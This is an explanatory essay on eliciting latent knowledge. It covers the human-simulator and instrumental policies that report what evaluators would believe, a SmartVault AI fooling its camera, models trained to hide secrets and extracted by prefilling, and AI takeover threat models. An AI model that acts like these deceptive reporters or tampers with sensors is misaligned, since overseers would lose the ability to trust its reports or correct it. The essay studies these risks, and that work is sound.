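# Could a powerful AI be safe without a solution to inaccessible knowledge?

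## What inaccessible knowledge is

Inaccessible knowledge is anything an AI system has learned that people can neither check for themselves nor obtain by training the system on things they can check. It matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, because people who cannot find out what a system knows may be unable to tell whether its plans are good for them.

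Suppose developers train a model to predict what a woman named Alice will say next. In training, a program adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on many examples. Developers can easily score these predictions by comparing them with what Alice actually says. A model that becomes very good at this has probably learned to infer something about what Alice is thinking, since her thoughts cause her words. But it outputs only predicted speech, so nobody can ask it what she is thinking. They can only ask what she would say under various conditions and draw their own conclusions.

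The example comes from a 2020 essay by Paul Christiano, in which he called such knowledge "inaccessible information". Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026. He also founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment.

### Checking and transfer

Under Christiano's definition, information can be accessible in two ways. People can check it directly, with the help of other accessible information, or it can be accessible through transfer, which means that the simplest model that supplies some accessible information also supplies this piece without being trained to. The set of accessible information starts with what people can observe and grows in these two ways until neither adds anything new. All other information is inaccessible.

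Transfer is a kind of generalisation, which is how a trained model behaves on inputs or questions that its training did not include. In the comments under the essay, Christiano sketched a version he called more formal but less correct. In this version, each question is a function *f* that takes a possible world and returns the answer in that world. He then considers the simplest machine that takes a coded form of each accessible question and returns its true answer. If some input makes that machine return the true answer to a further question *f\**, then *f\** is accessible too.

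What Alice will say tomorrow is clearly accessible. What she would do in a situation that an experimenter can set up is also accessible, at least statistically, through randomised trials. But people cannot check what she would have done in a situation that nobody can create. Accessibility is a matter of degree, and Christiano simplified by asking whether people could test something even once during training.

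It is harder to tell whether knowledge of events a year away is accessible. Developers can't practically wait a year to grade each answer, so they would have to rely on transfer from shorter-term predictions. If the simplest way to predict the next day were to simulate physics accurately, the model could run the same simulation for longer, and knowledge of the year's events would be accessible. If the simplest way were to use many short-range regularities, that knowledge might not be accessible. Christiano wrote that he did not know whether it is.

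A reader objected to the definition, arguing that the simplest model might output something false on questions nobody can check, in which case transfer gives people nothing. Christiano replied that he meant correct transfer. Neptune's weight is accessible if the model goes on to output the true figure, but not if it outputs 100 kilograms. The reader answered that people gain little from a correct transfer if they cannot tell it from an incorrect one. This seems right, and it makes "accessible" a weaker word than it sounds, because a fact can meet the definition even when nobody is in a position to rely on the answer.

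Whether Alice is happy is a much clearer case of inaccessible information. People can check whether she smiles or says that she is happy, but she may do both while miserable. The predictor may already have computed nearly everything needed to answer, because her mood helps to explain her words. It lacks what Christiano called the "last mile", the extra machinery that turns an internal representation into a statement people can understand. Predicting speech does not require that machinery, so the simplest predictor will not have it, and developers have to find a training signal that favours a model that has it. They could require answers about her mood to be plausible and consistent, but a human simulator, a model that answers with whatever its evaluators would believe, can also meet that requirement.

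Many ordinary questions have the same structure. People can check a bank statement, but they can less easily check how much money its owner could really spend. Anyone can see what is on a computer screen without knowing whether someone has broken into the computer. Scientific theories also go beyond what people observe. Physicists, for example, inferred the electron from the behaviour of larger things. Christiano was not much worried about such theories, because they are usually very simple. He was more concerned about knowledge that resembles intuition. A programmer who feels that some code will be hard to maintain may have no better justification than a long record of being right about such things. A large neural network could hold a great deal of knowledge of this sort, with no justification that a person could follow.

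### Ignorance, secrets and cost

A system that gives a wrong answer may simply not know the right one. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate the two cases by defining truthfulness and honesty apart from each other. In their example an AI answers questions about the weather from reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed but leave out sunshine. Its answer about sunshine is truthful if it matches the actual weather. It is honest if it is the answer that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable. For a question about a variable *Y*, the answer *y* is honest when

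Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the AI observes)

for every possible answer *ŷ*, with the probabilities taken from the AI's model and not from reality. An AI that knows little can therefore be honest and wrong. Getting it to report what it knows is a problem of honesty, and no amount of honesty will produce facts that it never learned.

Friedl and colleagues also point out that a fact is hidden only relative to somebody. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had identified it through a telescope. It stopped being hidden from Johann Galle in September 1846, when he observed it and corrected its calculated position by a degree. An AI may likewise have instruments that its questioners lack. Or both may receive the same data and only the AI can use it, as when a drone streams laser measurements that a person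 sees as a meaningless cloud of points. The problem concerns what the questioners cannot observe, because they cannot grade answers about it.

Inaccessible knowledge is different from a secret that someone has trained a model to keep. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes language models trained to use a fact while denying that they know it. One of them wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied, when asked, knowing the user's gender. The method that worked best in all settings was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model complete it, which often revealed the secret. The experimenters had put the fact into the model themselves, so they could tell when they had recovered it. With inaccessible knowledge, they would have no known answer to check against. Knowledge can also be inaccessible without anyone training the model to conceal it, if developers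 fail to build a way to get it out.

The boundary set by time and resources is the least clear of these. A fact that takes a month in a laboratory to confirm is accessible in the 2020 sense, because people can test it. But a method of getting at an AI's knowledge also has to be competitive, meaning that building the AI with it takes few extra resources and sacrifices little ability. For example, a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might need far more computation to train if it also had to explain to biologists why a given protein folds as it does. Scientists could then reach the knowledge in principle, but anyone who waited for them to do so would fall behind those who didn't.

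### The SmartVault

The protein example is from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an ARC report that gave the problem the name most researchers now use. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI to report honestly what it knows, including what its trainers cannot observe. The report's central example is the SmartVault, an imaginary building that holds a diamond. An AI operates the building's many locks and devices, and the owners see the room only through a camera.

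The AI uses a trained predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good the outcome seems in samples of predicted footage. A second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage gets a high rating from this model. The rating serves as a reward, the score that training or search pushes a system to raise.

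Some of the plans the AI finds will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Either plan earns a high rating. But the predictor could hardly predict what the camera would show without in some sense representing the tampering. If the owners could ask whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and get an honest answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to depend on an arms race between the owners' sensors and their AI.

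It is not obvious what it means for such a system to "know" something, and the paper does not claim to have a formal definition. It lists signs that together make a strong case that the AI knows a fact. The question is plainly about something in the world, and the false answer is very different from the true one. The AI can predict how people use the relevant words. Some feature of its computation also tracks the fact, which is part of why it predicts well. Philosophers could find fault with this list, but the paper's reply is that every method proposed so far fails in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the AI knew better.

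They also limited the problem to what they called narrow elicitation, which means getting honest answers to plain questions that people already understand. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain nudge him towards picking the number seven, by means no human understands. If an AI says he picked it by chance, that answer is acceptable. But if machines have replaced part of Bob's brain and make him say that Paris is the capital of France, an AI would be wrong to say he gave that answer because he learned it in school. The authors thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. If people can at least make sure they stay alive, well and free to become wiser, they can leave the harder questions about the future to their later selves.

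### Powerful, safe and solved

Whether a powerful AI could be safe while this problem stays open depends a good deal on what the words mean. "Powerful" here means broadly superhuman, or better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), uses "superintelligence" for something stronger, an AI far better than any human expert at practically every cognitive task where such an advantage is possible. A safety method could work for broadly superhuman AI and still fail for superintelligence.

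Carlsmith usefully defines "safe" as avoiding a loss of control, in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, on such a scale that they become the dominant actors on the planet, with humans sidelined or dead. A safe AI in this sense can still make mistakes, and people can still misuse it. An AI that nobody switches on would trivially meet this standard, so we also need to require that the AI be useful. Christiano includes this requirement in *Returning to ARC* (2026), where he explains in a comment that safety methods would "break down" if people could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI without the AI taking over.

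ARC set out to find a worst-case solution to ELK, a way of training that yields honest answers no matter how the AI thinks internally. The trained AI must run about as fast as the ordinary version and do its original task about as well, and it must never give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. A solution that works in practice has to meet a much lower standard, because it only has to succeed on the AIs that people actually build.

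Buck Shlegeris (2021), in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, explains why the two standards can give different results. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usually true, but a code that is secure under this assumption is also secure under milder ones. Shlegeris adds that training, unlike a hostile AI, is not an adversary. If half of the models that training might produce were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Finding one case in which a method fails therefore rules it out as a worst-case solution but leaves largely open how likely it is to work in practice.

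In 2021, Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible. In *Returning to ARC*, he guesses a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. So he thinks it more likely than not that these methods could work until then, even though nobody has a worst-case solution. He does not conclude that takeover is unlikely in the other 70–80% of cases, because developers may apply workable methods badly.

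People who expected alignment to go well generally gave Christiano and colleagues one of two reasons. Some thought ELK would prove easy in practice, even for very intelligent AIs. Others thought developers could get by with weaker AIs, whose work people can still break down and understand, until those AIs helped find something better. Nobody Christiano and colleagues had spoken to thought the problem was real and would never be solved, but would do no harm.

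The 2020 essay had already outlined much of this dispute in a few remarks near its end. Christiano discussed two proposals for supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors. In amplification, developers train an AI to imitate a person who has the help of many copies of an earlier AI, and then repeat the process. In debate, AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that the truth is easier to defend. He doubted that either could work alone at every level of ability, because sooner or later there would be knowledge that neither brings out. He did not think this problem was limited to the two proposals. He wrote that no approach he knew of "moves the needle", at least from a theoretical perspective, and called inaccessible information a plausible candidate for the hard core of alignment. He also acknowledged that his argument was informal and that its gaps might well leave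 room for a solution.

Christiano then briefly gave his own description, not MIRI's, of how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) approached the problem. MIRI is a nonprofit that had worked on the theory of AI risk since long before the current systems existed. He described its approach as "despair", plus the hope of finding some other way to produce powerful AI. This raises the possibility of building a different kind of AI without working out how to interrogate the current kind.

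Christiano ended by saying that he still considered amplification the best concrete strategy available and saw advantages in starting to scale something up. He also wanted researchers to work hard on the conceptual questions, because doing so could show early on whether amplification and debate are unworkable or need fundamental revision.

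## Why an AI might say what people believe instead of what it knows

The definition of inaccessible knowledge doesn't rule out obtaining it. Developers might find a training signal that leads an AI to report what it has worked out. Christiano (2020) took this possibility seriously in *Inaccessible Information*, then described what could prevent it.

### The 2020 argument

He starts with a model M that predicts what Alice will say and reports only facts people can check. He then supposes a related model, M\*, that uses all of M's machinery and also honestly explains what she is thinking. Developers want M\*, but it must be at least somewhat more complex than M, because if the simplest predictor described her thoughts, those descriptions would already be accessible through transfer. The developers therefore need a training objective on which M\* scores higher than M.

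Developers can easily find a test that M fails and M\* passes. They can train for correct answers to the questions they can check and for plausible, consistent answers to the rest. M fails because it does not describe Alice's thoughts, and it does not make up credible stories about them either, since that would also take extra machinery.

Unfortunately, there is another way to pass. Training uses a loss function L(x, y), which assigns a penalty to each output y on an input x. Whatever checks the developers dream up, they have to be able to compute the penalty, so the penalty is itself an accessible fact, and a model as knowledgeable as M can predict it. Christiano called the resulting rule the instrumental policy, or BAD for short:

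BAD(x) = the output y for which L(x, y) is smallest.

When someone asks whether Alice is happy, M\* translates its model of her psychology into words. BAD instead gives the answer that would most please the trainer, which M can already work out.

BAD may well be simpler than M\*, because it adds only a short description of the swap to M, while M\* needs the "last mile" of machinery and may need a great deal of it. Their scores depend on how much M knows. If M is weak, it understands the loss function poorly, and BAD will often misjudge which answers score well. But Christiano expected BAD to do at least as well as M\* by the time M reaches roughly human level. Both draw on the same knowledge, and BAD can give the honest answer wherever that scores best. BAD can also score higher than M\*, because the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to the people grading it. If the developers get every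 check right, the two policies score equally, and the developers may have little control over which one they get.

However, Christiano himself pointed out that BAD, despite its short description, takes more computation than reporting the truth, because it figures out what is true and then decides what to say. He did not see how to use this difference to favor truthful reporting. A preference for simple models seems to be an important part of why training works, and developers who replaced it with a preference for models that need little computation would probably get less capable models.

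A year later, Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, applied the argument to a training strategy developers might really try. They train an AI to do a job, such as making money, and also to answer questions, using only questions that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, it should mention the merger when someone asks. He thought a large fraction of optimistic machine learning researchers believed that answering honestly is a natural thing for the AI to learn. He worried that predicting people's answers is natural too, especially for an AI whose job already requires it to predict people. Such an AI can reuse its existing model of humans, but it may have to learn from scratch how to translate its own thoughts.

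### The direct translator and the human simulator

The 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues defined the same two policies more precisely, using Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate how likely the possible values of the others are.

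In the report's test case, the SmartVault's predictor does inference in a large Bayes net. One variable might represent whether the diamond is in the room, and another the voltage on a particular wire. Given the footage so far and the planned actions, the predictor infers all the other variables, including the future footage. If it predicts that a robber will tamper with the camera, some of the inferred values represent the tampering. The owners also do inference when they watch the video, but they use their own net, which has different variables.

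The developers now give the predictor an extra output, called a reporter, that answers questions using the predictor's calculations. The direct translator is a reporter that converts the values in the predictor's net into values in the human net, then answers from those. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the owners think of the diamond as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" or "out of the country". The translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the matching description.

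The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions from the predictor, both of which a person could see, and then runs the human inference on them. This fills in the human net with what the owners would believe after watching the video, whereas the translator fills it in with what they should believe.

Christiano had already written out this second calculation earlier in 2021. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a follow-up to his post on the naive strategy, he described an idealised person who reasons perfectly from what they observe:

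HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

Here q is the question, ω is what the person observes, s is a possible course of events, and O(s) is what the person would observe if s happened. The person works out how probable each s is given ω, then answers q from those probabilities. Only ω contains information about the particular case, so two situations that produce the same footage get the same answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a diamond that is on its pedestal in one world and gone in another, while the camera shows the same thing in both. When asked whether the diamond is still there, the simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

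Real neural networks are surely messier than Bayes nets, as the report acknowledges. But its goal is a method that works however an AI thinks, and an AI might think using a Bayes net.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Friedl and colleagues use this setting, but the numbers here are invented. An engineer labels 1,000 pieces that are simple enough for every label to be right. Under the honest policy, the model gives its own verdict, and under the simulating policy, it gives the verdict it expects from the engineer. For simplicity, assume the model's own verdicts are always true and its predictions of the engineer are always accurate. Both policies then agree with all 1,000 labels.

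The next 100 pieces have flaws so subtle that the engineer would miss every one. The honest policy correctly calls all 100 flawed, while the simulator passes them all. But the company doesn't know the right answers. If it asks the engineer to mark the policies' answers, the simulator scores 100% and the honest policy 0%, so adding these pieces to the training data would push the model towards simulation.

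Finally, suppose the company trains on a different set of 1,000 pieces. Ten of them fail when the clocks go forward, a flaw this engineer never notices, so 1% of the labels are wrong. The honest policy's answers now differ from those ten labels, while the simulator's answers match all 1,000.

| Invented data | Honest policy | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 pieces, all labels right | 100% | 100% |
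| 100 pieces with flaws people miss, marked against the truth | 100% | 0% |
| The same 100 pieces, marked by the engineer | 0% | 100% |
| 1,000 pieces, ten labels wrong in a predictable way | 99% | 100% |

It matters a lot that the mistakes are predictable. If the ten wrong labels were random misclicks, the true label would still be the best guess in every case, and neither policy would have an advantage on new data. If the engineer misses the clock flaw 40% of the time, with no pattern, "flawed" is still the more likely label, so the honest answer is still the best guess. At 60%, it no longer is. But if the engineer misses the flaw only late in the afternoon and the model can see the time, the simulator can predict the mistakes and match the labels more often than the honest policy, even at a modest error rate.

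The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) argues in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* that after a single wrong label, "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the data and "tell the truth" no longer does. With no wrong labels, he says, the AI has no reason to prefer either and might as well flip a coin. I would not take either claim quite literally, because training rarely requires a perfect fit, and it favors some rules over others that fit equally well. In the example, training would still produce the honest policy if its bias toward that policy outweighed the ten mistakes.

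Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that a training method favouring the honest reporter on perfect data will also favour it on data with few enough errors.

They thought bad labels were the easier half of the problem and listed several remedies. One is to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better, so that odd wording and borderline judgements no longer count as errors. Another is to train a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong, and drop the cases where the labeller then becomes unsure. Developers can also recheck the few examples that have an outsized influence on the reporter. The labels have to be more accurate when training needs more of them. With 10,000 examples, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. With a billion, the rate has to be around one in a billion, which they thought might be achievable with enough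 care. Even with flawless labels, though, the two policies would score equally well in training.

### What decides a tie

When two reporters fit the data equally well, which one results depends on what else the training favours. Developers can influence this by penalising a feature they expect the simulator to have.

Complexity is the most obvious difference that could lead training to favor the simulator or the translator. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to specify where each human concept sits in the predictor's net. This seems to favor the translator as long as the predictor is small. However, the simulator's size depends only on the human net, while the translator may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rule for turning that into "there are three people in the room" could be longer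 than a description of human reasoning.

Christiano and colleagues check this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. They imagine people who live in this world and see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. These people talk about objects that flicker, or drift diagonally, without knowing that each object is a particular pattern of cells. A translator has to store the patterns, and the space this takes grows in proportion to the number of cells in them. A simulator has to store only how the objects behave, which grows more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator can be the simpler of the two. (It may also have a head start in practice, if the predictor already contains a model of people that it can borrow.)

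Penalizing computation looks more promising, because the simulator must run the human inference to answer even one question, while the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. But in a net with 10<sup>13</sup> variables, looking things up could take a lot of computation too. The simulator also only has to reason well enough to match the training labels, which may not take much computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would make the translator decisively faster, and leaves the question for further research.

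They also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. Alexander compares this to testing a suspicious Chinese translator with a recording in Klingon. If the translator "translates" the Klingon just as fluently, they were probably never translating the Chinese. A human simulator could be caught the same way, because it needs only the footage and would keep working if the rest of the predictor changed. But a bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorising what its predictor should look like and giving nonsense answers when paired with a different one. This is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simple set of physical laws does.

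So these penalties help in some cases and fail in others. Finding out how often they would fail in practice requires experiments on real models.

### The impossibility theorems

In 2026, Friedl and colleagues turned the informal argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets in which some variables are decisions an agent makes and some are utilities, the scores it tries to raise. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. In the code example, the agent sees the code and gives an answer D. The true status of the code is Y, and the evaluator's verdict is E. The score U depends on D and E. There is no arrow from Y to U, because nobody can base a score directly on something they can't observe.

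A change in circumstances, such as a switch from simple code to deceptive code, is a change in how some of the variables get their values. Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every such change. A training strategy consists of a scoring rule, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that uses the rule and the data to produce an agent.

An honest answer can be false. The paper gives the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are 99% accurate. When the linesmen get an offside wrong and the referee believes them, the call is honest but untruthful. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call and the referee earns a reward for each correct one. The referee's best policy is to report their own best guess, so a reward for truth is also a reward for honesty. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty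 and truthfulness coincide completely once an agent is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question. If developers could give correct feedback on everything, they would create the right incentive, but problems arise on questions where they can't.

Economists have a related tool, the sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. But this works because the bidders already have goals and the auctioneer hands over the item. Developers want an AI that answers honestly later, when no reward depends on the answer.

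The first of the two main results, Theorem 5.1, covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth:

most probable value of E ≠ most probable value of Y.

Under this condition, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. This follows because the score is highest when D matches E, so an optimal agent gives the evaluator's verdict. An agent this capable also has an accurate model of the world, so it believes something different from the verdict it gives. The engineer who never notices the clock flaw meets the condition, but the one who misses it at random 40% of the time does not.

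The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how the world is and the agent's answer does not affect anything else that feeds into its score. This definition of robust capability requires optimality, so the theorem does not rule out an agent that accepts a 99% score for the sake of honesty.

Theorem 5.2 covers the more favourable case in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances. In this case, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, provided the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a score for giving the most probable truth with a score for matching the evaluator. The two scores favour exactly the same policies on the training data but diverge elsewhere. An agent that pursues the second score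 everywhere therefore looks perfect in training, and an indifferent strategy might produce it.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorem's strength and scope depend on the meaning of "indifferent". The formal definition covers a strategy that, "for all the developers know", may output either of two agents. If this describes only the developers' ignorance, most current training probably qualifies, but the theorem then shows only that developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent. If it describes the algorithm's actual behaviour, the theorem is stronger but applies to fewer cases, because ordinary training favours some solutions over others. We would then need to know whether training favours honest agents, which the theorem doesn't address.

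The paper's abstract rules out any feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour and produces honesty with certainty, which is somewhat broader than what Theorem 5.2 shows. The theorem would not apply to developers who gave feedback on behaviour alone but used an algorithm that favours honest agents. It also doesn't quantify the risk. A strategy that produced a simulator once in a million attempts would fail to solve ELK by the paper's standard of certainty, though many people would still want to use it.

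The formal setting is also easier than the real one in some respects. Friedl and colleagues assume that the AI and its developers share the same set of variables. This excludes ontology mismatch, where nothing in the AI's picture of the world corresponds to human concepts. They consider only questions about the values of variables, and they assume the evaluator has a correct model of the world, which they admit is too optimistic.

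One way around the theorems is to examine how the model computes its answers. The translator and the simulator may give identical answers in training, but they compute them differently. Christiano suggested in 2020 that even a crude understanding of what a policy is doing might distinguish the two. He knew of no concrete proposal for doing this, but also no clear reason why it couldn't be done. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to provide feedback during training.

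Another approach is to build in a bias towards honesty. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a system that learns from text without treating what people write as fact. If an author writes X, the training data record that the author wrote X, and the truth of X is a separate, unobserved variable. The system must always consider that the author may have written X because it is true. A single fact can explain why many independent sources agree, so the researchers expect training to favour that explanation over imitating each source separately. They describe this as an assumption that needs empirical support. They also say that their design only partly mitigates the ELK problem, and that the full problem is outside the paper's scope.

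Friedl and colleagues note that their results apply to systems of this type as well as to agents, so everything depends on whether the bias is real. There is some reason to doubt that it is. People write what they believe, so when a false belief is widespread, "people believe X" explains the text better than "X is true" does. In those cases, the designers need the variable labelled as the truth of X to still represent whether X is true, even when no direct measurement is available to correct it.

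## The argument that safety requires a solution

An AI is not dangerous merely because it knows things that nobody can get it to report. The knowledge might just go to waste, as an expert's does when she retires without writing anything down. In his 2020 essay, Christiano described three conditions that would turn this missed opportunity into a danger. His argument also needs two further premises, one of which he set aside for a longer discussion and one of which he left unstated. In full, it runs:

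1. People care about facts that are inaccessible, so they cannot choose between plans by looking only at the consequences they can check.
2. Using inaccessible facts is a competitive advantage. People who act only on what they can check will lose ground to agents that use everything they know.
3. Some AIs can use inaccessible facts to gain influence, because they pursue a long-term goal that is itself accessible.
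4. Somebody will build such an AI, on purpose or by accident.
5. Nobody will stop it in time.

If all five are true, AIs with goals of their own could divert some or almost all of civilisation's resources, and people would need the same knowledge to keep those resources. Christiano thought the first three were enough to make the problem real, and that the remaining question was how big it was.

### Stealing a strategy

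The premises rest on an idea that Christiano calls strategy-stealing. Suppose AIs with goals nobody wants control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The researcher Jessica Taylor argued that the people could split into 99 groups, each as strong as the AIs. If every group gathers influence as effectively as the AIs do, by symmetry each should end up with an equal share, and people should expect to keep 99% of the total. Each group can do whatever the AIs do but keep the gains for itself. People don't have to know what they want to use those gains for, as long as they can decide later.

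For this to work, every plan A that serves an AI's goal needs a counterpart A\* that serves people over the long term without leaving them worse off in the short term. People also have to be able to recognise A\*. An AI that wants to make paperclips, for example, can pick out A if "A leads to lots of paperclips" is accessible. But if "A\* leads to human flourishing" is inaccessible, people can't pick out A\* even if it exists. They would then have to either make sure that no one acts on facts like the one about paperclips or find a way to access the fact about flourishing.

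Copying can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. One commenter on Christiano's account worked through a game between a cautious player and a reckless one. The cautious player values winning at 3, a win for the other player at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. The reckless player values winning at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first and can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If the cautious player passes, the reckless player gets the same three options. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

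The reckless player will press, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is better than 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The cautious player can foresee this, so the options at the start are worth:

- press: 0.6 × 3 = 1.8
- pass: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- surrender: 2

The cautious player surrenders even though both players know everything about the game. Taylor's argument assumes the game is zero-sum, but it isn't when one side has much more to fear from a disaster. Human bodies create a similar imbalance, because an AI could threaten to release a plague and people could not make the same threat in return. Carlsmith imagines AIs that value only spreading and would burn up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else could not do the same.

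So full access to what AIs know would not guarantee that people keep up. Christiano believes the strategy-stealing assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. He thinks it is most likely to fail because people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones.

### Settling for what people can check

One objection to the first premise is that people could pick something they can check and have AIs pursue that. If Christiano cared only about his life expectancy, and it were accessible, he could ask an AI which actions would make him live longest and then take them.

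However, most people want more than this, and much of what they want can't be observed directly. They care about what other people think and feel, for example, and would not settle for smiling faces on a camera. Indicators also become less reliable once a capable AI is trying to raise them, because it may find ways to do so that nobody notices, without improving what they measure. Judging plans by their results centuries from now is no easier. People may need a long time to work out what they value, and they want their moral conclusions to be right, not just to be convinced that they are.

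A better objection is that people don't have to judge the far future. They could ask their AIs for things that will be useful whatever they later decide, such as safety, resources and control over their own affairs. An AI would then only have to work out which plan leaves its users in a good position next year, rather than which plan leads to a good civilisation in 300 years.

Christiano relies on this substitute in his own proposals, but he thinks it still requires inaccessible facts. Whether people will be in a good position next year depends on which technologies turn out to be valuable, what the political situation is, and whether someone is manipulating them or their surroundings. When a reader asked whether this was the problem with using amplification to gain influence on people's behalf, he agreed, because the AI would have to judge how good a situation actually is. He added that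 he had not become more pessimistic about amplification.

Another reader proposed formally measuring a person's resources by how well she could achieve a goal, averaged over many possible goals. Someone who becomes better able to paint every house blue probably also becomes better able to do what she really wants. But the reader conceded that this average is also inaccessible, because it depends on things nobody can observe directly and on how well people could pursue goals they will never pursue.

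The first premise therefore holds, but it is weaker than it first appears. People need to know fairly ordinary things about their near future, and getting an AI to report those may be much easier than getting it to report what a good universe would look like.

### The company that only runs A/B tests

To support the second premise, Christiano asks readers to imagine a company that makes every decision by A/B test, using only measures that are easy to check. It would show two versions of something to different customers and keep the version that scores better. The company would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain, its customers' goodwill would run out, it would do no useful research, and it would eventually get into trouble with regulators.

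Christiano worries that people who rely on what they can check would fare badly against AIs that can also take into account what people can't check. These people could make a visible gain without noticing the harm it did, such as leaking critical information or alienating an important ally. Their rivals could also lure them into bad deals by hiding the drawbacks. He expects inaccessible facts to matter even more in biology, cybersecurity and finance than in ordinary business.

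The company is a caricature, offered only as an aid to intuition. Real managers can't measure goodwill precisely either, but they use their judgement, and people working with AIs would do the same. The premise is convincing only if the AI's judgement is much better than theirs and they have no way to make use of it. In an interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and justifies it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. The physicists can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse. If they keep refusing in similar cases, they give up a large part of what their AI could do for them.

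AIs also might not build up much important knowledge of this kind. Perhaps they can justify most interesting conclusions step by step, or perhaps the things people can measure are good enough. Christiano doubted this would last but wasn't sure how bad the problem would get, or how early. Nobody can settle that with a thought experiment, and the size of the disadvantage matters because people might well accept a small one in exchange for safety.

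Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, agreed that there was a competitive problem but doubted that access to the knowledge would solve it. In her review of the essay, she pointed out that debate trains AIs on what would convince a human judge, while amplification relies on what a person would come up with after thinking for a certain time. Both are stand-ins for what people want to know, which is how to achieve their goals. Even if nothing exploits the difference between the two, relying on a stand-in reduces performance, while a paperclip maximiser can apply everything it knows directly to making paperclips.

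Kosoy considered it likely that safety and performance inherently trade off. In that case, a method for unlocking inaccessible information would either create a new way to attack the system or reduce its performance. She did not prove this or estimate the size of the reduction. But if she is right, honest answers would not be enough to make aligned AIs fully competitive, and people would need some other protection. She hoped for a period in which aligned superhuman AIs are running and dangerous ones are not, giving people time to set up defences.

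### One quantity or any quantity

The third premise concerns what AIs pursue. Christiano argued that for things to go well, one particular quantity, how well things are going for people, has to be accessible. But "danger just requires anything to be accessible", as long as it is a long-term goal that an AI can serve by gaining influence.

For example, developers might train a model to maximise its reward over the next 50 minutes, and the model might generalise to maximising its reward over the next 50 years. Even if it doesn't generalise so neatly, it may be able to predict some other quantity that is natural in its own representation of the world, but that nobody chose and people might not have a word for.

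One objection is that a model trained on short tasks will do nothing coherent over longer periods. Christiano thought the best reason to expect this was that models lack the necessary knowledge and abilities. He expected models that gained them to use them somehow in situations far from their training, particularly if developers search through many models.

This makes the premise plausible. Many goals would make an AI dangerous and few would make it safe, but we can't infer from this which goals an AI is likely to have, because training does not pick a goal at random. If training strongly favours goals close to the ones developers intend, the number of dangerous goals matters much less.

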